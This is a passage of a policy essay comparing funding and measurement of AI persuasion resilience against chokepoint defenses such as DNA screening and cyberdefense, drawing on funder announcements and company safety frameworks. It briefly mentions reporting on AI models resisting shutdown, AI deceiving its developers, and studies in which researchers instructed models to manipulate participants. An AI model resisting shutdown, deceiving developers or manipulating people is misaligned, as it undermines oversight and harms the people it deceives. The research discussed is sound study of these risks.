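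The most encouraging result concerns employees as a group. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. The training didn't help and may have made people more likely to fall for phishing. But employees could also report suspicious emails, and their combined reports identified new phishing campaigns quickly without overloading the security staff. Suppose an email goes to 1,000 people, of whom 100 would eventually click. Training that lowered the failure rate by 1.7 percentage points would prevent 17 clicks. If early reports let the company delete the email from every inbox after half an hour, when 30 people had clicked, they would prevent 70. A test that scored each employee separately would miss this benefit.

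### Rehearsals and undercover tests

Election offices and governments also run exercises. In December 2023, the Arizona secretary of state's office held one in which election officials faced AI-generated fakes, including an imitation of the secretary of state, Adrian Fontes. A month earlier, European Union institutions and member states had rehearsed their response to cyberattacks and disinformation ahead of the 2024 European elections. Such exercises mostly test plans. They may reveal that a county has nobody to call when a fake appears, or that two agencies each expect the other to issue the denial. They usually produce a list of things to fix, which helps the participants but doesn't show whether one state is better prepared than another.

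Organizers could compare election offices by sending twenty of them the same six recordings, three genuine and three fake, at unannounced times during an agreed month. They would record how long each office took to decide whether a recording was genuine and how often it was right. Without the genuine recordings, an office could get a perfect score by calling everything fake.

Some tests of institutions resemble the trial orders that investigators place with DNA suppliers. In October 2024 the campaign group Global Witness sent TikTok, Facebook and YouTube eight advertisements containing threats or false claims about the American election, with some letters replaced by numbers and symbols. TikTok approved four of them and Facebook one. YouTube approved four but asked for identification before it would publish any. The test measured the share of harmful advertisements that got past review, and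 anyone could repeat it each year. With only eight advertisements, TikTok's true approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 84 percent. The test also leaves out ordinary posts, which need no approval, and it can't show how voters would have reacted, because Global Witness withdrew the advertisements before they could run.

Newsrooms sometimes face tests they never agreed to. In November 2017 a woman working with Project Veritas, a group that runs undercover operations against news organizations, told the Washington Post a false story about Roy Moore, a Senate candidate. Reporters found inconsistencies and published an article about the attempted deception instead. This is good evidence that the Post's checks worked on that occasion, but weak evidence about newsrooms in general, because a newsroom that believed such a story might never find out it was false.

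Real attacks can be studied afterward as tests. International IDEA's *Resisting Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference* (2025), described in its subtitle as a stress test for democracies, draws lessons from foreign interference in Georgia, South Africa, South Korea and the United States. These cases are more realistic than any exercise, but like Romania and Moldova, they are hard to compare because the attacks differed.

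### Deceiving people in order to test them

Realistic tests of manipulation usually involve deceiving someone. Staff at UC San Diego Health knew that fake emails would come, though not when, and the medical center had assured them that their results would not affect their jobs. A test can still do harm. In December 2020 the internet company GoDaddy sent its employees a fake offer of a $650 holiday bonus, then told those who responded that they had failed a security test. It apologized after they complained. The emails that deceive the most people are often about things people badly want or need, so making a test more realistic can also make it crueler.

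Citizens have not agreed to anything like an employer's security policy. If a government tested voters with a false message about polling stations, some might miss the vote. If the test became public, people would also have reason to doubt the next genuine correction. The University of Zurich's secret experiment on Reddit caused a scandal even though no government was involved.

Surveys avoid much of this problem. NewsGuard tells respondents the facts about each false claim once they finish, and participants in the main headline studies gave their consent first. For tests of conversations with AI, Ferrara recommends volunteers or simulated people, with strong ethical oversight. Simulation harms nobody, but it doesn't measure how real people respond. In *Proactive Defense*, Volkova, Dupree and colleagues (2025) use AI models to find and rewrite manipulative passages in a text. They then measure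 "inoculation effectiveness" with software that analyzes features such as the text's emotional tone. This measure doesn't show whether any reader has become harder to persuade.

A compromise would be a panel of volunteers who agree to receive test messages at unannounced times over the next year, much as the medical center's staff did. The messages could concern something harmless, such as the opening hours of an invented museum, and the organizers could correct each one within the hour. Volunteers would probably become more alert after the first few tests, so some messages would have to be true to show whether the volunteers had begun to reject everything. The organizers would also have to stop volunteers from forwarding the messages to people who had not agreed to take part, so they could not measure how far a false message spreads.

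## Whether the measurement gap explains what funders and governments do

The claim that uneven measurement distorts spending on AI defenses rests on three premises:

1. Chokepoint defenses receive more money than resilience to persuasion.
2. They receive more than their effect on risk warrants.
3. The measurement gap is one of the causes.

Even if chokepoint defenses get too much money, the difficulty of measuring resilience to persuasion may not be the reason. Politicians might, for example, avoid programs against manipulation because they expect opponents to call them censors.

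### Who gets the money

The largest recent commitment is the $1 billion that OpenAI announced for cyberdefense in September 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes it as credit against OpenAI's own products. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) says the company is offering the credit to water utilities, grid operators, local governments, small banks and others with few security staff, and aims for them to use it up within six months. If each dollar of credit costs OpenAI 40 cents to supply and recipients use only half of it, the company will spend $200 million, which is still 100 times the $2 million fund that OpenAI and Microsoft set up for societal resilience.

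The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has a separate program. Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, wrote that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants. Persuasion is not one of the program's four areas, though the foundation plans to add others. Coefficient Giving, a large American charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, expected to make more than $100 million in biosecurity grants in 2026.

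Funders have offered much less for work closer to persuasion. In October 2024 Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, offered up to £200,000 each to about 20 research projects on protecting society from AI, or up to £4 million in total. The call covered cyberattacks as well as deepfakes and misinformation. In its *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient Giving planned $8 million to $10 million in funding for AI tools that improve forecasting and reasoning, such as fact-checkers, but it later scaled the plan back.

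In August 2026 OpenAI gave 14 policy projects a total of $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits. According to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), five of them are meant to build a more resilient society. The closest to persuasion is a study of how well South Korea's National Assembly oversees the government. The study looks at polarization and the use of evidence, but it concerns legislators, and none of the 14 projects is about helping the public resist manipulation.

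These figures support the first premise, but they don't separate chokepoint defenses from other spending. Zaremba's plans for biology include diffuse defenses such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air, and he gave no breakdown by area. If only a fifth of the $130 million went to chokepoints, that would still be $26 million, well above the amounts in the last two paragraphs.

The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes another program, which has granted $50 million to community organizations and committed another $50 million for 2026. The foundation had asked for projects that support AI literacy, strengthen civic life or create economic opportunity, but recipients may spend the money however they choose, according to the Associated Press (2025). Some of the money may well make people harder to manipulate, though nobody could say how much. A funder who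 cared mainly about countable results would be unlikely to give unrestricted grants to 208 organizations.

The comparison also depends on whether ordinary institutions count. The BBC's license fee brings in about £3.8 billion a year, and a trusted broadcaster is one of the main ways a country corrects false stories. Schools cost far more. But if broadcasters and schools count as resilience to persuasion, ordinary security budgets count as chokepoint defense, and the research firm Gartner forecast that organizations worldwide would spend $213 billion on information security in 2025. The first premise is therefore fairly safe for money that funders set aside for dangers from AI. Whether it holds for society's spending as a whole depends on which institutions are included.

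### Whether chokepoints get too much

A very uneven budget can be the right one. Suppose a program's protection grows with the square root of its budget, so that four times the money gives twice the protection. A funder who thinks biosecurity would do three times as much good as resilience work on the same budget should then spend nine times as much on biosecurity, because only at that ratio would the next dollar do equal good in either place. By the same rule, a split of $100 million to $2 million would be right if biosecurity did about seven times as much good on equal budgets.

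For some chokepoints, the case for concentrating money is even stronger. In IFP's model of DNA screening, coverage brings little benefit until it passes 50 or 60 percent, so a funder who paid for half the coverage and then switched to funding schools could waste most of the money spent on screening.

The value of each kind of program depends heavily on how bad the worst cases are. Suppose the chance of an engineered pandemic that kills 10 million people is one in a thousand each year. That is an average of 10,000 deaths a year, so a program that cut the risk by 2 percent would save an average of 200 lives a year. A program that cut the harm from AI manipulation by 2 percent would do as much good only if that harm were as bad as 10,000 deaths a year. People will judge this differently depending on how they weigh an election decided by a forged recording, or a decade in which citizens couldn't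 agree on basic facts. Even if two people agreed on all the evidence, their estimates of the harm could easily differ by a factor of ten.

Persuasion can also kill. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that the broadcasts of one radio station, RTLM, caused about 10 percent of the participation in the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. Some resilience work also defends against pathogens, because a manipulation campaign that kept a tenth of the population from taking a vaccine during a pandemic would undo part of what biosecurity funders had paid for.

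None of the announcements above includes an estimate of what another dollar would achieve in each field, so the second premise remains unproven. Chokepoints may be underfunded too, since IFP counts fewer than 50 people working full-time on DNA screening. If so, the premise can only be that resilience is even more underfunded.

### The reasons funders give

Funders rarely say they chose a program because its results were easy to count, and they might not say so even if it were true. Their stated reasons are still worth checking because some fit the measurement explanation better than others.

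Zaremba wrote that the foundation's four areas lie "at the intersection of large, near-term risks and immediate impact." Work with an immediate impact often produces figures early, so this preference could favor countable projects. But two of the four areas would be unlikely choices for a funder looking for easy figures. There is no agreed measure of whether an AI model would deceive its developers, and the foundation wants to study AI's effect on young people because good evidence is lacking. Concern about near-term risk doesn't clearly explain why persuasion was left out of the four areas either, since people already talk to persuasive chatbots every day.

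OpenAI gave two main reasons for its cyberdefense program: AI-enabled attacks will become far more common within months, and the organizations that run essential services lack the staff and money to prepare. Neither reason is about measurement, but the work does produce plenty of numbers. On a related project to repair open-source software, OpenAI reports 858 issues identified, 263 patches produced and 143 patches accepted by the people who maintain the software, so about one finding in six has led to an accepted fix. These figures would be useful for advertising the work, but that doesn't show that OpenAI chose the work for the figures.

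Coefficient Giving says its biosecurity budget is growing because the danger is large and urgent. AI could help people develop biological weapons, and well-meaning scientists could create mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules.

Coefficient Giving made its Forecasting Fund inactive on March 30, 2026, although it still makes important forecasting grants through other funds. The closure may look like the streetlight effect, because better public judgment is a diffuse benefit. But the funder gave no reason in its notice of the closure or in the earlier notice that announced the winding down, so the closure isn't documented evidence of the effect.

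Forecasting seems to fit the measurement explanation poorly, because few kinds of intellectual work are easier to score. In one common method, a forecaster who gives an 80 percent chance to something that then happens receives a penalty of 0.04 (0.2²), while one who says 50 percent receives 0.25. If money followed only measurable results, forecasting's funding would have been among the safest. But it is hard to measure whether accurate forecasts lead officials to better decisions. The closure would fit the explanation only if Coefficient Giving had cared about that outcome and been put off by the lack of evidence for it.

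The call for proposals contains better evidence, but it is mixed. Coefficient Giving predicted that AI companies would improve their models mostly on tasks that are easy to measure and clearly valuable, and said it wanted to support what they might neglect. It was deliberately trying to avoid the streetlight effect. Yet it expected to support more projects on forecasting, which has a clear score, than on sound reasoning, which doesn't. It said this was because it had more confidence in its vision for forecasting. That confidence may have come partly from having a good score, but it may also have come from years of experience with forecasting grants.

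### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion and Google added it

AI companies also decide which dangers to test for before releasing a model. These decisions involve less money than the grants, but the companies publish more of their reasoning, and within five months two of them made opposite changes to what they test for.

In its first safety framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI tracked four risks: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. It rated each on a scale from low to critical. In one of the persuasion tests it developed, human judges compared a model's arguments with replies that people had written on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. By late 2024 it had rated its best model, o1, a medium risk for persuasion.

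OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the revised version of April 2025, tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that speeds up AI research. To qualify, a risk must meet five criteria:

- **Plausible.** Someone can describe how the AI would cause the harm.
- **Measurable.** Tests can closely track a model's potential to cause it.
- **Severe.** It could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
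- **Net new.** Nobody could cause it in the same way with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People would feel the harm at once, or nothing could be done to prevent it from unfolding.

OpenAI thus makes measurability an official condition for close attention, the strongest documentary support for the third premise in any of these cases. But it did not say that persuasion failed that condition. It wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria" and mentioned its definition of severe harm in the same sentence, so severity is the more likely reason. It added that many of these risks need solutions from society as a whole. It also said it would keep studying persuasion, banning political manipulation with its products and investigating influence operations.

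Outsiders have inferred other reasons for OpenAI's exclusion of persuasion. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, could find only one technical ground, the rule that harm must be instantaneous or irremediable, and objected that mass persuasion might be impossible to stop once it had begun. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

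The revised framework's second list, called Research Categories, also counts against measurement as the main reason. It covers dangers that OpenAI can't yet test rigorously but wants to understand. Nuclear and radiological weapons are now on it, partly because nobody can study them fully without access to classified information. OpenAI left persuasion off this list, which would have been the natural place for it if poor measurement had been the only problem.

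Google DeepMind made the opposite choice in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to the dangers in its own framework (Google DeepMind 2025). Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that the company had by then developed new tests of models' ability to manipulate people, including some with human participants. Six months later, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King 2026) presented nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. Researchers told AI models to manipulate participants' choices about simulated investments or dietary supplements. The models were least effective on health, and success on one subject did not predict success on another. Google released the materials so that others could repeat the studies.

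The order of these events doesn't settle whether the metric or the attention came first, because a company already worried about manipulation would pay for tests and change its framework at about the same time. OpenAI also dropped persuasion as a category even though it had tests for it.

Law is another possible influence. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. The code may have prompted Google's change two months later, but that is a guess. OpenAI has said that legal requirements shaped one of its later documents.

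That document is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet European and Californian rules. It covers harmful manipulation in much less detail than the other three dangers. For cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, OpenAI estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be and sorts models into risk tiers. It does neither for manipulation, because its approach there is still at an early stage. It thinks monitoring manipulation after release will often work better than testing for it beforehand. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation for handling the most serious risks. The company used that framework again in September, when *Path to Astra* announced OpenAI's first model to reach the critical level for cybersecurity.

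The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is also tentative, calling its threshold for manipulation "exploratory" and the research behind it nascent. A model would reach the threshold if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google recommends the same security against theft for such a model as for one that could help with biological or cyber attacks. It argues against costlier protection because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society can defend itself.

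That last point assumes that people are resilient to persuasion, which nobody has a good way to measure. If that is too optimistic, the lack of a good measure has done harm by leaving the assumption unchecked, even if funders and governments don't prefer countable work.

Anthropic came closest to giving poor understanding as its reason. In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company recognized that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but wrote that it did not yet understand this capability well enough to make commitments about it. The measurement gap therefore has a documented influence on how the three companies treat persuasion, especially on how precise their rules are. It can't explain why OpenAI and Google moved in opposite directions, since both faced it.

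### Governments with the same gap and different budgets

The United States has gone further than any company in withdrawing from this work. In 2016 Congress assigned the State Department's Global Engagement Center to counter propaganda by foreign states. By 2024 the center had about 120 staff and a budget of roughly $61 million. Republicans in Congress accused it of helping to suppress conservative opinion, and its legal authority expired in December 2024. In April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the office that had taken over its work, saying it had spent millions of dollars to silence and censor Americans. Former officials replied that it had worked against foreign propaganda abroad.

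Other offices closed or shrank in the same year. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence in February, citing more pressing priorities and the risk of abuse. CISA, the cybersecurity agency, stopped its work on election disinformation. In August the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said she would close a center that tracked foreign influence campaigns, calling the center redundant.

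Measurement was no better in 2016, when Congress expanded this work, than in 2025, when the government ended it, so the measurement gap can't by itself explain the reversal. Different people held power by then, and they had a different view of what the offices were doing. Better figures might even have hurt the offices, because proof that the Global Engagement Center changed what millions of people believed would have given critics who feared censorship more reason to close it.

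The American government also cut work that it could measure well. CISA's work on software flaws is easy to audit, yet the agency lost about a third of its staff in 2025. In May of that year, a presidential order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the rules on DNA screening, but the White House did not issue the new policy until November 5, 2026, about 15 months after the deadline. Good measurement does not seem to have protected either program from a change of priorities.

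Sweden, by contrast, opened a Psychological Defence Agency in January 2022 to detect foreign influence campaigns and help the public resist them. The agency started with roughly 100 million kronor a year (about $10 million), or around a dollar per Swede. The Global Engagement Center's budget was about 18 cents per American, but it worked mainly abroad, so the two budgets paid for different work. Sweden can't measure resilience to persuasion any better than the United States can, but it has a long tradition of preparing the whole population for war and is close to Russia.

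The European Union is also willing to fund this sort of work. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed AgoraEU, an €8.6 billion program for culture, media and civil society from 2028 to 2034. Most of the money would go to purposes other than countering disinformation, including film and the arts, but the program would also support independent media and civic groups, which help make a country hard to deceive. In November 2025 the Commission also announced a European Centre for Democratic Resilience.

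These cases show that a government can pay for resilience without a good measure of it. Measurement may still affect how much a government spends, since Sweden might spend ten times as much if its agency could prove what it had prevented.

### What the rival explanations predict

Several other explanations could produce the same pattern of spending. They make different predictions, so the evidence can favor some over others.

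| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Measurement gap | Hard-to-count biosecurity work is short of money too, and spending on resilience rises once a good metric exists |
| Deadlier worst cases | Funders support whatever might prevent mass deaths, even if its results are hard to count |
| Clearer interventions | Funders who invite proposals on persuasion receive few that are ready to carry out |
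| Diffuse benefits | Private money is scarce for anything that protects everybody a little, and governments have to step in |
| Commercial fit | Companies favor defenses that use their products, and funders with nothing to sell do not |
| Free-speech disputes | Spending changes with the party in power, and neutral programs such as reading lessons survive |
| Doubts about persuasion | Spending rises after studies find large effects and falls after they find small ones |

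Biosecurity is a useful test because the worst case is equally deadly whichever defense a funder chooses. One defense whose results are hard to count is the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans biological weapons. It has no inspectors, and its effect on governments' behavior is almost impossible to observe. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that its annual budget, about $1.4 million, was smaller than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. A small budget is what we would expect if funders neglect defenses they can't measure. But politics could explain it just as well, since governments have disagreed for decades about whether to allow inspections, and the United States rejected a draft agreement on them in 2001.

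Zaremba includes diffuse biosecurity in the foundation's plans, although each person in a building gains only a little from cleaner air. This counts against the idea that funders avoid diffuse benefits in general. It is weaker evidence against the measurement explanation, because an engineer can test an air cleaner in an afternoon. Funding for AI model safety is stronger evidence against that explanation. Britain's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025, nearly four times the size of its earlier grants for protecting society, although alignment may be even harder to measure than resilience to persuasion. Fear of the worst case explains that choice better than ease of measurement does.

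Commercial interest explains much of OpenAI's billion dollars. A utility that uses free credit to learn to find flaws may become a paying customer when the credit runs out. The credit also couldn't have paid for teachers, so under the earlier test for bias, much of this money could not have been redirected. OpenAI could still have offered similar credit to newsrooms and election offices for checking suspicious recordings. But commercial interest can't be the whole explanation, because Coefficient Giving sells no biodefense product and also puts far more into biosecurity than into public reasoning.

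Commercial interest might also influence what companies count as dangerous. The skill that lets a chatbot talk someone into a bad investment also makes it a good tutor or salesperson. A company might hesitate to list one of its product's main attractions as a catastrophic risk. No document shows that this motivated OpenAI, which kept its ban on political manipulation.

There was more reason to doubt the size of the effects when some of these decisions were made than there is now. OpenAI dropped persuasion 14 months before Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat champion debaters at changing people's minds. Later evidence has been mixed. Most of the change in opinion faded within months, and eight weeks of covert persuasion had little effect. If doubt is the main obstacle, funding should rise after studies that find large effects and fall after studies that find small ones. It is too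 early to tell whether this is happening, because many grants take a year or more from proposal to payment.

Some rival explanations overlap with the measurement gap. DNA screening has clear next steps partly because NIST's tests and undercover orders show which suppliers need help. Funders doubt that media literacy works partly because few trials have followed whole populations. A program officer may sincerely reject a media literacy proposal for lacking a clear plan, but the plan may be unclear because measurements are missing. Ease of measurement was also hard to separate from politics in foreign aid. In disaster policy, voters' neglect of prevention did not seem to result from an inability to see it. Free-speech disputes are the clearest exception to this overlap, because better measurement would not resolve them.

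On present evidence, fear of mass deaths probably explains more of the charitable spending than the measurement gap does, and the politics of free speech explains more of what the American government did. The influence of measurement is best documented in the companies' safety rules. It plausibly affects grants too, but no funder in these cases has acknowledged this, and no comparison separates its effect from other causes.

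### What rejected proposals could show

Funders already hold better evidence on whether measurability affects their choices than their announcements contain. OpenAI received more than 400 responses to the call that led to its 14 policy grants. Coefficient Giving told applicants that it would judge how likely each project was to succeed and how much it could improve important decisions. If funders kept their reviewers' scores, a researcher could compare proposals with equal scores and see whether the ones with countable results were more likely to be funded.

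Suppose 40 proposals received the same score for expected benefit, and the funder supported 12 of the 20 with countable results but only 5 of the 20 without. The gap would be 35 percentage points, though with so few proposals the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 64. The comparison would still not detect bias in the scores, such as a low score for every unmeasured program.

An experiment could avoid that problem. Researchers could write two versions of a proposal for media literacy lessons, with the same budget, teachers and evidence about the likely effect. Only one version would promise a yearly count of something, such as certificates awarded, that doesn't measure whether the lessons work. Participating program officers would each see one version, chosen at random, among a dozen other proposals. If the version with the count won more money, the difference would be a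 direct estimate of the streetlight effect. Program officers who knew the purpose of the study might hide their preference, so the researchers would have to wait until afterward to tell them which proposal was the test.

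## How to allocate when one side lacks a good measure

An experiment on funders' choices would take years, and funders have to divide their money in the meantime. The main proposals for dividing it differ on how to treat a program that might be excellent but whose effects nobody can yet measure.

### Comparing estimated harm

A funder can set the counts aside and ask experts how much harm each program would prevent, which treats both kinds of defense alike.

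*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert studies the question and answers privately, discusses the answers with the others, then answers privately again. An organizer combines the final answers. Experts give a range as well as a best guess, so a funder can see how unsure they are.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts over three rounds in late 2025. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide. Assuming no new safeguards, the average estimate was 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks and 12.8 percent for false information. If the same budget would remove the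 same share of either risk, and protection grows with the square root of spending, a funder should spend about 2.7 times as much on weapons and cyberattacks as on false information. That is a far more even split than $100 million to $2 million.

But Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which defenses work, so the assumption of equal shares is a guess. Their figure for false information covers only errors that AI systems spread inadvertently. Deliberate influence campaigns are a separate category, which 22.1 percent of the experts named among their three greatest concerns, while 26.8 percent named weapons and cyberattacks.

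Some experts have estimated the effect of particular defenses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports 46 experts' estimates of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median estimate was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. In that scenario, the two measures together would save at least 850 lives a year on average (0.85 percent of 100,000). A funder can compare that figure with the expected benefit of other uses of the money.

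Such estimates can be badly wrong. In a trial by the nonprofit Active Site, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared the results with the predictions of 77 experts and skilled forecasters. The median prediction was that 27 percent of the AI group would complete the three main tasks, but only 5.2 percent did, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group. On written tests, experts had instead underestimated AI. Most people on the earlier panel thought AI would not match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

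The 77 also disagreed about the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. A quarter of them put it at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter at 1 percent or more. The ordinary average of those two figures is about 0.5 percent, while averaging their logarithms, a common method for small probabilities, gives about 0.07 percent. A funder could therefore make a biosecurity program look about seven times as valuable by choosing the ordinary average.

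The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think probabilities of this kind have no sound basis. In "AI as Normal Technology", an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that insurers can count past car accidents and poker players can calculate odds, but nobody has a comparable record or model for AI catastrophes. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), good expert panels are also expensive, and few people know both AI and the field at risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adds that experts may give too much weight to a recent, highly publicized failure.

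These are good reasons to distrust precise figures, but a funder who refuses to estimate still has to divide the money, and any division implies a view of what each program is worth. Writing that view down at least lets other people challenge it.

Experts can also estimate some effects of persuasion. Chen and colleagues calculated that a campaign using AI conversations might pay $53 per vote gained. Each conversation might cost $2.64, with only about five cents going to the AI model. If a public warning halved the effect of each conversation, the campaign would pay about $106 per vote. The calculation assumes that conversations in a real campaign would work as well as those in surveys, but a funder can use it to compare a warning's effect with its price.

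### Reserving a share for unmeasured work

A funder who doesn't trust the estimates could set aside part of the budget, perhaps 10 percent, for promising work that nobody can measure yet. Coefficient Giving has two policies with a similar purpose.

*Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) describes how Coefficient Giving divides money among four broad views of how to do good. One favors evidence and measurable gains, and another favors preventing rare disasters. DNA screening and resilience to persuasion could both fall under the second, so the policy doesn't guarantee resilience any money, but the reasoning about diminishing returns behind it still applies. Karnofsky guessed that in fields such as AI risk, ten times the money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a funder has ten equal sums and ten fields to choose from, and one sum does 5 units of good in the best field and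 1 in any other. At that rate, putting all ten sums into the best field does 10 units of good, while putting one into each field does 14.

If there are only two fields, and returns diminish in the same pattern at every budget, the funder should give the better field ten times as much as the other, which would still get about 9 percent of the money. Karnofsky adds that the argument fails if one option is better by orders of magnitude, as some people believe preventing pandemics is.

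The second policy is a willingness to back projects that will probably fail. In Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths is worth the same as one with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. In 2016 the organization, then called Open Philanthropy, also described a danger close to the streetlight effect. Karnofsky feared that staff would avoid good grants because they expected trouble explaining them in public. The organization therefore tried to have staff choose grants first and have other people explain them publicly later.

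A reserved share can also keep ineffective programs funded. If a funder expects nine grants in ten to fail, ten failures in a row are only weak evidence of a problem, because they would happen 35 percent of the time even if the funder was right about the odds. Bad luck becomes an unlikely explanation only after about 30 straight failures (4 percent). Past successes were also easy to recognize. Coefficient Giving mentions Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, which doctors could test by counting polio cases. A successful media literacy program might leave no such evidence, and then the funder couldn't tell it from a failed one.

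Coefficient Giving's staff forecast whether their grants will succeed and later check those forecasts. The organization also says it tries to fund only groups with "clear goals and legible outputs", and turns down projects when it can't say what success would look like. This policy protects against vague promises, but it could bring back the preference for countable work that the reserved share was meant to offset. It would be fairer to require programs to predict an outcome. A school program might predict that, a year after the course, its pupils will tell true claims from false ones better than pupils who didn't take it, and agree to lose its funding if they don't.

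### Favoring chokepoints until resilience programs show effects

A more cautious funder would give the money to chokepoint defenses until tests had shown that resilience programs work. This would keep the funder from paying for well-meant programs that do harm, as the prison visits for teenagers did, and would give people who run resilience programs a strong reason to test them.

The result depends on what counts as showing an effect. If a good trial with individuals is enough, some resilience work already qualifies, such as the warning about AI persuasion that Orchinik and Rand tested. Telling people which side the model would argue for made no significant further difference, so even a general notice might help when nobody knows what a chatbot is trying to do. But people might stop paying attention to the notice after seeing it many times.

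A resilience program may never pass a test that requires it to reduce successful manipulation campaigns across a whole country, but DNA screening would fail an equivalent test too. A funder applies a double standard by accepting good test scores from screening but demanding proof of prevented harm from resilience programs.

The rule can also perpetuate itself, because a funder who supports only proven programs won't pay for the large, expensive trials that could prove new ones. Anyone who adopts the rule should make an exception for research and say in advance what result would be good enough. Waiting for evidence makes most sense when a mistake would be hard to undo, as with a new national curriculum. It makes less sense for an on-screen notice, which a company could test in a week and remove within an hour.

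### Making resilience the main approach

Narayanan and Kapoor would make resilience the main defense against AI catastrophes. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organizations adapt slowly. Since experts are unlikely to agree about the risks, they favor policies that would help in almost any future, such as protecting the free press, improving AI literacy and building early warning systems.

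They contrast this with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands through measures such as export controls and bans on open-weight models. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call that approach "brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint". Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get around, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known, and one discovery that made training cheaper could defeat the controls. They also think that limiting AI to a few companies would concentrate power and expose many products to the same flaw.

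Narayanan and Kapoor, like many others in the field, use "resilience" broadly enough to include DNA screening and software patching, because both protect society without restricting AI itself. Of the three chokepoint defenses, only chip controls restrict AI, and they consider those a modest intervention but not very effective at keeping dangerous abilities from spreading. Their argument is therefore a poor reason to move money from DNA screening to schools. They call many of their proposals "no regret" policies, but with a fixed budget, funding any policy, such as support for newspapers, leaves less money for others, such as vaccines.

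Critics reply that society may not have decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within 2 to 10 years and soon surpass the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor assume. It also predicts that the boldest users, rather than the most cautious, will determine how fast AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for slow organizations to adopt a technology. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) opposes a race to build powerful AI partly because there is a limit to how fast many social processes can go. That limit is also a reason to doubt that resilience will be ready if companies race anyway.

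Rare catastrophes make the problem worse. Software companies got better at patching partly because early computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage and showed them what to fix. An engineered pandemic might kill millions before anyone could learn from a smaller one. *AI is not normal technology*, another reply to the essay, particularly emphasizes biological threats when discussing this kind of risk.

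Some resilience measures take much longer than others. Pupils who start a media literacy course at age ten won't vote for eight years, whereas an election office could set up a hotline for checking recordings in a few weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing AI models before release could give defenders more time, though they think limits on access would add only a few months. That could be long enough to set up a hotline, but not for the pupils to reach voting age.

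They also suggest a political reason for the neglect of resilience, separate from the difficulty of measuring it. Resilience requires legislators and many agencies to cooperate, which the American government does badly, while a president can act alone to restrict a few AI companies.

### What a study is worth

A funder can pay to reduce its uncertainty before choosing a program. Suppose a $100 million resilience program has a 40 percent chance of preventing $300 million of harm and otherwise prevents none. A chokepoint program that costs the same reliably prevents $150 million of harm, and the funder can afford only one of the two. A perfect study would show in advance whether the resilience program would work.

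| Harm prevented, in millions of dollars | If the resilience program works (40%) | If it doesn't (60%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the chokepoint | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Fund resilience | 300 | 0 | 120 |
| Do a perfect study, then choose | 300 | 150 | 210 |

Without a study, the funder should choose the chokepoint. A perfect study raises the average by $60 million because it lets the funder switch to resilience when that is better. The funder should pay up to $60 million for it, and nothing for a study that couldn't change the decision.

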